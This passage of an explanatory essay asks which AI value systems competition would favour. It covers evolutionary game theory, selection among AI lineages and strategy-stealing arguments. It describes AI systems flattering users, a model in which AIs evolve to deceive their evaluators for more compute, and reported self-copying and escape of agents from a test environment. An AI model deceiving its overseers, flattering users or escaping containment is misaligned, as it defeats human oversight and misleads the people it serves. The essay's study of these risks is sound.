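# Which AI value systems would survive competitive selection, and would we endorse them

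## What it means for a value system to survive, and for us to endorse it

Companies train AI systems to follow certain goals and rules, and those companies compete for users, money and computing power. Competition changes which systems people use, so it may also change which goals and rules are in use. This raises the questions of which values would last and whether people would approve of them after thinking it over. Most of the tools for answering the first question come from evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how types of behaviour spread through a population, while the second is a question for ethics.

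Two hypothetical AI services give advice on health and money. They run on the same model, charge the same price and give answers that are equally convincing at the time. One, Careful, spends part of its budget on its users' long-term good by checking months later whether its advice helped and retraining on what it finds. The other, Lean, does neither. Users cannot see the difference when they choose, so both services attract them equally well. But Lean spends the money it saves on computing power to run more copies of itself. Rival firms compare the two services' accounts and imitate Lean, without anyone having decided that users' long-term good is unimportant.

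The two services have different value systems. A value system is the set of goals and rules that guide what an agent or institution does, whether they are written down or only show in its behaviour. A value specification is a written statement of the values developers want an AI to have, such as a constitution, a model specification or a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation). Careful and Lean could publish identical specifications, so anyone who tracked only the documents would miss the change.

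Selection is change in a population caused by people or machines copying or keeping some variants more than others. Fitness is the rate at which they copy and keep a variant, so a fitter variant isn't necessarily a better one. Fitness also depends on circumstances. If users could see the follow-up work and would pay extra for it, Careful might be fitter than Lean. A lineage is a line of AI systems that inherit weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), prompts or specifications from one another. Lean's successor belongs to Lean's lineage if it starts from Lean's weights, even under a new name.

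### The replicator equation

The basic equation of selection is the replicator equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - f_{\text{mean}})$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is its fitness, and $f_{\text{mean}}$ is the average fitness, weighted by share. A type gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when it is below. This follows because, if the number of each type grows at rate $f_i$, the whole population grows at rate $f_{\text{mean}}$, and a type's share grows at the difference between the two.

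Suppose the number of running copies of Careful grows 2% a month and that of Lean grows 12%, and Lean starts with 1% of the total. Average fitness is then 2.1%, and Lean's share at first rises by 0.01 × (0.12 − 0.021) a month, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice. After 46 months Lean has half the population and is gaining 2.5 points a month, and after 92 months it has 99%. Over those 92 months, the number of Careful copies also grows more than sixfold.

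None of this depends on genes. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the same equation describes a culture in which individuals imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. The meaning of "fitness" varies between papers. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) uses it only for the factor by which a type multiplies, $e^{f}$, and treats $f$ as a growth rate. Both quantities rank types in the same order, because $f$ is the logarithm of $e^{f}$.

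The equation cannot introduce a type that nobody has tried yet, so a population made up entirely of Careful would stay that way forever. It also replaces luck with averages, an omission that matters a good deal for AI. *Redefining Fitness* derives the equation as the limit for an infinitely large population.

### When fitness depends on everyone else

Careful and Lean had fixed growth rates. More often, how well a type does depends on which other types are around, and game theorists describe such cases with payoff tables. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

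In the prisoner's dilemma, two AI firms each choose whether to spend money on users' long-term good. Spending builds public trust in AI advice, which raises both firms' profits, but each firm bears its own costs.

| | Spend | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cut** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm earns more by cutting, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other spends, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cuts. Both therefore cut and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 if both had spent. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has exactly one, in which both firms cut.

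Now treat the payoffs as fitness in a large population of firms, and let $x$ be the share that spend. A spender earns $3x$ on average and a cutter earns $1 + 4x$. Cutters earn $1 + x$ more whatever the value of $x$, so their share grows from any starting point above zero. As it grows, the average payoff falls from 3 towards 1, even though selection favors the higher-earning firms at every step.

A coordination game works differently. In one example, two AI agents negotiate for their owners, and each can be candid or guarded about what its owner wants.

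| | Candid | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Candid** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Guarded** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents are candid and one in which both are guarded. Everyone earns more in the candid one. In a mixed population where a fraction $x$ of agents are candid, candid agents earn $4x$ and guarded agents earn $2 + x$, so candour spreads only if more than two thirds of agents practise it. Below that threshold it dies out. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy that wins from the wider range of starting points risk-dominant, which here is guardedness. A population may therefore be guarded because it started with too few candid agents, not because guardedness is the better policy.

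If each type does best while it is rare, selection produces a stable mixture of types rather than a single winner. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave this effect as one reason to doubt that competition strips out all values.

### Four ways to last

"This value system would survive" can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

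Survival can mean that a value system spreads when it is rare. Lean does this, starting from 1%. Candid agents cannot spread this way in a guarded population, but they persist easily once they are the great majority.

An incumbent's ability to hold its ground is a separate property. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it recovers after a small one-time invasion by a different type. Let $\pi(a \mid b)$ be the payoff to $a$ when it meets $b$. John Maynard Smith's definition, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires of an incumbent $\sigma$ that for every possible newcomer $\mu$, either $\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma)$, or the two are equal and $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu)$. The definition includes the condition for ties because a Nash equilibrium can be much weaker than it looks, as a third table shows.

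| | New | Old |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Old** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If everyone plays Old, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But nobody loses by switching either, so being an equilibrium doesn't protect Old from being displaced. A few players can drift into New by accident, and as soon as two of them meet, they earn 2 and begin to spread.

A third sense concerns luck. In a finite population, chance can carry a type to extinction or to complete takeover. Traulsen and Hauert use a model in which one individual reproduces at a time and replaces another chosen at random. They show that when all types are equally fit, a single copy in a population of $N$ takes over with probability $1/N$. Their formula also implies that a lone variant that reproduces 10% faster than its 99 rivals still dies out about nine times in ten. In a population of only ten, a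 lone variant that reproduces 10% slower takes over about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for one with no disadvantage. Many millions of copies of an AI system may be running, but only a few companies decide what values go into them, and the number of companies may be the population size that matters for a lineage's survival.

Because of luck, early success also does not reliably predict eventual success. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* constructs games in which selection works against a newcomer while it is rare but still favours its eventual takeover. A stricter notion, stochastic stability, identifies what is still common in the long run when small random changes keep occurring.

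Finally, a value system can last because someone has fixed it in place. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered two ways to do this. The first was for digital minds to verify that every copy matches the original before running it. That would stop random copying errors, but Bostrom doubted that it would stop changes that come from learning, growth or recombining parts of different minds. The second was a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could tax or ban unwanted variants. He argued that anything smaller would fail, because a territory that gave up some productivity for its values would lose ground to territories that did not. Values that last in this way survive because of whoever held power, so their survival is not evidence of how they would have done in open competition.

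### The worry in Bostrom and Alexander

Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution's past record gives good grounds to expect it to keep going in desirable directions. In one of his two scenarios, people copy their minds into computers and replace one mental function after another with cheaper specialised modules, until there is great wealth but no conscious being to enjoy it. In the other, the workers stay conscious, but endless drudgery crowds out humour, love, art and play. Agents that keep such things, whom he calls eudaemonic, could survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero, much as Careful grew sixfold while its share fell to 1%. Bostrom saw no strong reason either for or against assuming that the future will favour such outcomes.

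A decade later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the pattern to companies, armies, universities and states. When agents compete for one thing, they may get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who do so prosper, and the rest have to follow or disappear. In the end, everyone is in the same relative position as before, but what they gave up is lost. In his best-known example, rats on a crowded island make art until a sect gives it up to spend more time foraging. Fewer of the sect starve, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander named four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the partial tendency of markets and elections to reward those who satisfy customers and voters. He expected technology to weaken the first two and to disconnect markets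 and elections from what people want, and he doubted that coordination could keep up.

Both essays argue from imagined cases and assume that what people value puts its holder at a competitive disadvantage. Alexander's point about customers shows where that assumption can fail. Lean beats Careful only because users cannot see what Careful does for them.

### Three standards of approval

Bostrom rejects the idea that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world simply because they are fitter. If a pathogen killed every mammal, he argues, it would have proved the fitter, but its victory would not be a good thing. Subtler arguments try to find some merit in survival, but this example is enough to show that winning and deserving approval are different properties. Approval therefore needs its own standard, and people use at least three.

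Present approval is what people favour now, with their current beliefs and habits. Approval after informed reflection is what they would favour if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Goodness judged impartially gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, whoever is judging. Bostrom moves between the first two when he asks whether a world of alien minds would be worthwhile from our current point of view, and then whether we would favour it on reflection.

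A landlord's choice of AI assistant shows how all three can differ. One assistant praises the landlord's decisions. Another points out mistakes and serves the landlord's considered interests, including in disputes with tenants. A third gives the tenants' interests the same weight as the landlord's. Today the landlord likes the flatterer best. After learning what harm the flattery had done, the landlord would switch to the second assistant, but might think it over for years without ever wanting the third, which an impartial judge would choose. Philosophers disagree about whether enough reflection would eventually lead the landlord to choose it too.

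Endorsing a value system is best understood as approving of it after informed reflection, rather than accepting it because it won. Present approval is a poor test of AI values in particular, because an assistant that spreads by pleasing its users also shapes the opinions by which they judge it. Impartial goodness would be a better test if people agreed on what it requires. Reflection can be influenced too, especially if people reflect with the help of the systems they are judging, and different people may reach different conclusions. But it lets people find out that they were wrong about what they liked.

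### The premises of the argument

The fear that competition will leave the world with values nobody would endorse rests on four premises, and each can fail separately.

1. **AI values are under selection.** Systems must differ in their values, successors must inherit the differences, and copying must depend on them. If developers settle values by decision and competition never reaches those decisions, the premise is false.
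2. **Values affect who wins.** They might not, if every capable agent would gather resources in the same way whatever it meant to do with them afterwards.
3. **Selection favours particular values.** In the coordination game the winner depended on the starting point, and in small populations it can depend on luck. Competition could then be fierce without pushing in any consistent direction.
4. **The favoured values are ones we would not endorse.** This is a claim about ethics as well as about selection, and the replicator equation has no term for it.

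An optimist who expects competition to reward honest and helpful AI needs the same first three premises as the pessimist, and the two disagree only about the fourth.

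## Whether AI systems and AI companies are under selection now

The first premise, that AI values are under selection, has a standard test. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, stress that these conditions don't require DNA or even life, so a prompt or a company can also meet them.

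AI products plainly meet the conditions for selection, since people use some far more than others and build new ones out of old ones. It is less obvious that AI values do, because they must affect which systems people copy. When a model wins on price, its values spread with it, but the opposite values would have spread just as readily.

### What people copy, and how faithfully

| | What varies | Who copies it, and how faithfully | What decides how far it spreads |
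|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Wording, rules, tone | Anyone; exact as text, less so as behaviour | Test scores, popularity, convenience |
| **Model weights** | Versions and fine-tuned variants | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public; exact until someone retrains them | Capability, price, users' ratings |
| **Written specifications** | Rules and their order of priority | Developers; exact as text, loose as behaviour | Mostly the developer's own decision |
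| **Companies** | Strategy, safety policy, culture | Rivals and departing staff; loose | Revenue, investment, regulation |

Prompts come closest to the textbook case of selection. People share them as text, so a rule such as "ask before spending money" can be copied any number of times without changing. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes automated methods that repeatedly vary system prompts, test the results and keep what works. But behaviour is inherited less reliably than text, because the same rule on another model may produce either a careful agent or one that keeps asking its owner about expenses as small as a parking fee.

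Copying weights is also exact. A million running copies of one model have identical weights, so selection cannot favor one copy's weights over another's. The variation is between versions, and there are far fewer versions than copies. New weights differ from old ones mainly because somebody retrained them, whereas in biology copying errors supply much of the variation. If a developer trains a successor from scratch, the successor inherits no weights, and any inheritance of values comes through the training data, the specification and the methods.

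Traits also spread between lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing mixes lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". A lineage gains little from a useful trait if its rivals have it within months. But the trait itself may still spread very fast, and its survival matters more to the question of which values last than the survival of the lineage where it began.

Specifications are the weakest case of the four. A rival can easily copy a published constitution, but models trained on the same text may behave differently. Few customers are likely to choose a model for its specification, so a specification probably spreads because its developer keeps it or because its model succeeds for other reasons.

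Companies vary and grow at very different rates, but they rarely have offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith ranks evolving populations from paradigmatic to marginal. Using this scheme, Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal because they grow without clearly reproducing. AI companies are marginal for the same reason, and there are so few of them that luck can decide which company's values survive, even without competition between larger groups such as countries.

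### Separating selection from redesign

Developers can change a model's values on purpose while competition changes which models people use. The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolving populations, keeps the two apart. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that suits AI:

$$\Delta z_{\text{mean}} = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{f_{\text{mean}}},\, z\right) + \text{mean of } (z' - z)$$

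Here $z$ is any measurable trait, such as how candid a model is, and $f$ is the factor by which a type multiplies in one generation. The first term measures selection and is positive if candid models multiply faster than average. The second term includes the effect of retraining. In it, $z'$ is the trait in a model's successors, and the mean gives more weight to models that leave more successors.

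Suppose two models have equal shares of the market. One scores 0.8 for candour and the other 0.4, so the average is 0.6. If use of the candid model stays constant while use of the other triples, their shares become a quarter and three quarters, and selection has lowered average candour by 0.1, to 0.5. If the developers also make each successor 0.15 more candid than its parent, the average ends at 0.65, which is higher than it started even though selection favoured the less candid model.

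The rise in average candour would last only as long as developers kept paying for it, so the rise alone would not show that the market rewards candour.

### From selfish AI to domesticated AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known argument that selection will go badly. He argued that competition between companies and between militaries will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends to.

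Selection starts with ordinary business decisions. Firms hand more work to AI agents because agents are cheaper, and they check that work less after months without an error. Some firms give their agents looser rules, replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with looser rules has all of a stricter agent's options and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on average and competitors to copy it. Agents that are harder to switch off also last longer. Altruism evolves among animals through kinship and returned favours, but Hendrycks doubts either would protect humans from AIs that greatly surpassed them.

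The point about options holds only if nobody penalizes the extra options. A client may refuse to deal with an agent that would cheat, and a court may ruin its owner. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread, so the argument also depends on whether selectors can tell the two apart.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet people made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. The result depended on what the breeders wanted, and some wanted fighting dogs. A population is domesticated, in this sense, if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. AI is domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Boudry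 and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs started copying themselves and competing for computing power unsupervised.

Human choosers can breed for good traits, but they can also breed for bad ones without meaning to. Darwin called this unconscious selection when farmers did it. The firms that imitated Lean wanted lower costs, and they ended up with a population of advisers that never check whether their advice helped. Lean isn't selfish in any ordinary sense, since it doesn't seek power and wouldn't resist being switched off. Ramsey and Tao hold that selfishness is not the source of the danger from evolving AI. The example supports them on this point, because it shows that a population can lose something valuable even when none of its members are selfish.

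### The exchange over "evolvable AI"

In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, brought the dispute into the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral, but they think the line is much easier to cross. Their standard example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races appeared in it without anyone designing them.

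Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them. One is that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and even if its developer selected for docility, a platform that uses it later may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that a variety of breeders should produce a variety of AIs rather than one domineering type. If a platform breeds an AI to be addictive, Boudry attributes the harm to the platform's greed, as with cigarettes, rather than to blind evolution.

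That argument addresses the prediction that AI will be power-hungry, but it leaves much of the concern about values in place. Selecting AI systems for engagement can still shape their values, no matter who does the selecting or how deliberately. Having many different developers doesn't prevent this if most of them are paid for the same thing.

*Evolvable AI* also objects that farmers selected for traits like fleece and milk, which don't affect who is in control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which does. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Boudry and Friederich's own paper explains why this comparison is weak. A chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, but they expect developers to build systems that do, because such systems will be more powerful.

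Boudry is more persuasive about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Variation and copying are automatic, but this is still breeding, because people chose the problems and success on them largely determines which agents have descendants.

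In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry shifted the argument to what breeders can observe. They argued that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests are poor at catching rare, catastrophic failures. They added that a more useful system may also be less controllable. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that people will be selecting on outward behaviour but says that this was true of all domestication until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing of genetics. That precedent is less reassuring for AI because a breeder could live with a dog for years before trusting it with children, and a dangerous dog could not be copied into a million homes overnight.

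Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which they broke into host computers to do it, but say this is not yet a result of evolution. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a reader of Boudry's essay replied that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The break-in is strong evidence that containment can fail, but selection would also require escaped copies to persist, differ from one another and pass on their differences.

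If that ever happened, half-hearted control could make matters worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare it to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. Both sides want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that announced the original paper, the paper's authors demand that central human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete". Regulators would still need to know when a system had become evolvable enough to need such control. Rana and Singh object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that the line between breeder and ecosystem has no measurable thresholds yet.

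### How deception could spread under human control

Boudry reasonably argues that deception will evolve only if deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and if deceptiveness is heritable and pays off in the environment where selection takes place. In Harris's mathematical model, all of these conditions are met while humans still control reproduction.

In the model, each AI program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Fitness needn't rise over time. If every program designs just one successor, each worse than the last, the population declines forever because people have nothing better to choose. Long-run success depends on the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation. A mediocre program can therefore beat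 an excellent one by designing much better successors.

Harris adds two assumptions to get steady improvement. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locking keeps good designs from disappearing. A locked line with fitness $f$ multiplies by $f$ every generation, so the best locked lines outgrow everything else, and nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest reachable fitness.

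Deception enters as a second source of fitness:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Fitness is the sum of $f_C$, which comes from real capability, and $f_D$, which comes from misleading the people who evaluate the program. The two parts evolve independently. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, so only a program at both maximums reaches 11. If one locked line has a fitness of 11, another has 10, and they start out equal in number, the first outnumbers the second by more than 100 to 1 after 50 generations. Harris proves that the average of each part converges to its own maximum, so deception reaches the level that adds most to fitness, even though capability can contribute ten times as much.

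In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that explaining selfish AI by deception is circular, because a system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. In the model, programs that happen to mislead evaluators get more computing power even though no program wants anything, so no earlier motive is necessary.

The model assumes that deception increases fitness, which Boudry denies. Laboratories retrain an AI system when they notice it behaving deceptively, so deception seems to lower its fitness. The same equation can represent this with a negative $f_D$ for any deception that evaluators catch. But $f_D$ is then highest for whatever kind of deception still gets past them, if there is any. Retraining therefore favours honesty only to the extent that evaluators can distinguish it from deception.

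Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what humans do, and its lineages cannot borrow from one another, although real ones constantly do. It also assumes that deceiving people does not reduce an AI's real capability. If it did, there might be no point at which deception and capability both reach their maximum. As a remedy, Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This suits programming better than advice on health or money, which usually takes human judgment to evaluate.

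### Acquired preferences

All of this assumes that AI systems have values for selection to act on. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have none of their own. Living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do so. A language model doesn't maintain itself, takes its goals from users' prompts, and has absorbed human preferences from its training text, so it has no built-in motive to preserve itself or to dominate anyone.

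Even if this is right, selection can still act. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, and a preference that a model learned from text can vary, pass to successors and affect sales just as an inborn one can. The argument is more relevant to where selection starts. Selection among language models begins with a broad stock of human preferences and no drive to survive, so such a drive would have to come from training, a developer's design or many rounds of selection.

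### What users and rivals have selected so far

The clearest case of selection on an AI's character was accidental. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off.

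Users' ratings acted as selection by determining which tendencies training strengthened. The withdrawal was a deliberate choice to overrule that selection, prompted partly by complaints from other users. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. The remark is meant to reassure, but the flattery arose through selection on parameters and training procedures.

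Users can also keep a model in service, as they did with GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users, many of whom missed its warmth, campaigned for its return, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. A small group's attachment had kept the model available for six more months. Hendrycks had predicted that AIs would last longer if people came to depend on them, and this happened with GPT-4o without any sign that the model was trying to bring it about.

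Rivalry has also changed the companies' own rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI made this plan to imitate rivals before any had released such a system. To use it, the company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

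In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The decision rested on a forecast of what competition would do. The market had not driven Anthropic out of business for keeping the commitment, or replaced it with a less scrupulous competitor. Heylighen describes how animals evolved to spit out bitter berries, which spares them from being poisoned, and calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. A company that gives up a rule because it expects to fall behind competitors is doing something similar. Competition can therefore lead companies to abandon a value before it has eliminated any of them, even if their forecast is wrong.

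There is also evidence on the other side, including one of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, the web browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a near-monopoly, but it became known as slow, unstable and insecure, and users left for more reliable browsers. Microsoft then imitated its competitor by moving to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, and it retired Internet Explorer in 2022.

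Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that the race to release new AI models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that successive models have scored better on alignment tests. This is good evidence that competition hasn't simply eliminated safety, but weaker evidence that buyers reward it. As the Price equation shows, developers can raise the average safety of models even while selection pushes it down. Comparing systems that differ only in their values would settle the question, but this is hard to do outside simulated markets of language-model agents. Internet Explorer's users could tell when a page failed to load, but someone who takes bad financial advice from an AI may need ten years to find out. By then, the developer will have trained many successors on that person's positive rating of the advice.

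## Whether an agent's values affect whether it wins

Lean beat Careful because Careful spent money on its users' long-term good and Lean didn't. But Careful's owner could have run the service exactly as Lean did for ten years, taken most of the market, and only then begun to look after users. If agents with any values can wait like this, competition does not select between good values and bad ones, and the second premise, that values affect who wins, is false.

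### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumed that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. More generally, the assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy, so their values don't put them at a competitive disadvantage.

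Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, and another wants people to be happy. Neither can do much of what it wants with its current resources, so each does better to start by acquiring money, computing power and protection against attack. If both are capable, they will work out the same best strategy for acquiring these things. Their behaviour differs only when they start using what they have acquired, after the contest for resources is over.

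If this is right, each value system keeps roughly the share of resources it started with. Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them hold 99% of the world's resources, and a rogue AI holds 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rogue AI and able to do whatever the rogue AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the rogue AI, which leaves people with 99% of the influence. Christiano took this argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

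The term "strategy stealing" comes from an older proof in game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, since an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Both players would then always win, which is impossible. The proof works because the rules treat the players alike and both want three in a row. Competition over the future may lack both features. Taylor's argument also needs a prize of fixed size. If rivals can destroy part of the prize to get a larger share of what remains, a rival that doesn't mind destroying it has an option that the others would hate to copy.

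The first step of the reasoning is what philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis, that almost any goal calls for power and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of its leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the fear that AI will seek power and disempower humanity. This is a problem for strategy stealing, because if some agents have little use for power, the agents that do seek it will probably end up with more, and values will have affected who wins. Christiano's assumption concerns what well-meaning agents could do, but they would still have to choose to do it.

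*The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and Christiano considers AI alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AI but cannot control its goals, then building one is a winning move only for somebody who happens to share those goals. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai raised a related problem that would remain even if AI were obedient. People make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its user will defer to those mistakes too, so a user who cannot understand a subtle strategy cannot steal it. Christiano replied that the user's instruction would be much more open than "start a car company" and closer to "gain influence that I can use later, and keep me in control of it". The AI would judge for itself which resources were worth having. Dai was not persuaded, because some of Christiano's earlier proposals had described AI with much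 narrower instructions.

### How much happiness slows expansion

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to space. In his scenario, two neighbouring civilisations start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Every probe needs engines, fuel, factories and an AI with enormous stores of data. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry an instruction to start creating happy lives once expansion is over.

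Shulman guessed that this instruction might add a billionth to the data the probes carry and slow them by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than either side might gain or lose through luck.

Even a trillionth would decide the race if it went on forever, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the race must end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians to burn fewer resources for speed as the end approached, since there would be fewer places left to reach. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Such patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

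The argument holds only for agents whose values can be satisfied later. A Eudaimonian loses little by creating happy lives a few billion years late. But if Careful neglects its users for ten years, they live with ten years of bad advice, and later spending can't undo that.

### Where strategy stealing fails

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When a family hires a carer for a grandmother, the carer supplies the labour, the family's values direct it, and the grandmother is what the family values. Carlsmith is confident that AI will eventually outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work. But human values could still compete, because people could have highly capable AI systems earn and defend resources for them and then use those resources in ways that need not be efficient.

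Good values might still be at a disadvantage. It may be harder to train an AI to pursue people's good than to pursue something measurable, such as clicks, though better technical methods could remove that difficulty. Carlsmith is more interested in disadvantages that come from what the values themselves require, which would remain even if an AI followed them perfectly.

He also thinks that Alexander's essay on Moloch fails to distinguish two problems with different solutions. One is an arms race in which both countries would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. The race is negative-sum, meaning that it leaves them with less in total than they could have had, and an agreement both could trust would end it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such agreements, particularly if technology makes commitments easier to verify, and visible commitments can even be an advantage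 in themselves. The other problem is a rival that likes the race, and an agreement would not help against it.

His main example is a rival with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser that reaches a new galaxy, by contrast, would rather turn it into paperclips than burn it to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner, so it would willingly agree with the Eudaimonians that neither side will burn galaxies. The locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because burning galaxies to expand faster is what it wants to do. The Eudaimonians could copy it only by destroying the galaxies they were racing to reach. If attack is easier than defence, they would also have to match its weapons, and it would not agree to disarm.

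Carlsmith gives several other ways strategy stealing might fail. Moral constraints are the most familiar. An agent that refuses to lie, for example, cannot copy a strategy that depends on lying. Similarly, if the most efficient way to grow involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, an agent that objects to these must either grow more slowly or do some of the harm it wanted to prevent. People sometimes cite the competitive success of liberal societies in reply, but Carlsmith points out that this evidence covers about a century and only a small part of the range of possible political systems.

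Some values also create vulnerabilities that rivals don't share. For example, an AI that wants to keep biological humans alive has to protect them from engineered diseases, which a rival made only of machines can ignore. An agent that doesn't care about value drift, the gradual change of values from one generation to the next, saves resources because it doesn't need to check what its successors want. It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt some values than others. And an agent that never reflects on whether its methods are wrong can act sooner than one that does, even if it would have been horrified by what it concluded.

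These cases make it likely that *some* possible value system could beat ours, but they don't show that anyone will build it or that competition favours worse values on average. Carlsmith admits that he gets to choose a different rival for each case, and a real rival might have constraints of its own or something fragile to protect. Locust-like values look the most threatening because agents could drift into them. An agent that comes to want power for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants it for a purpose, so selection could gradually push agents that way.

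### What one percentage point does

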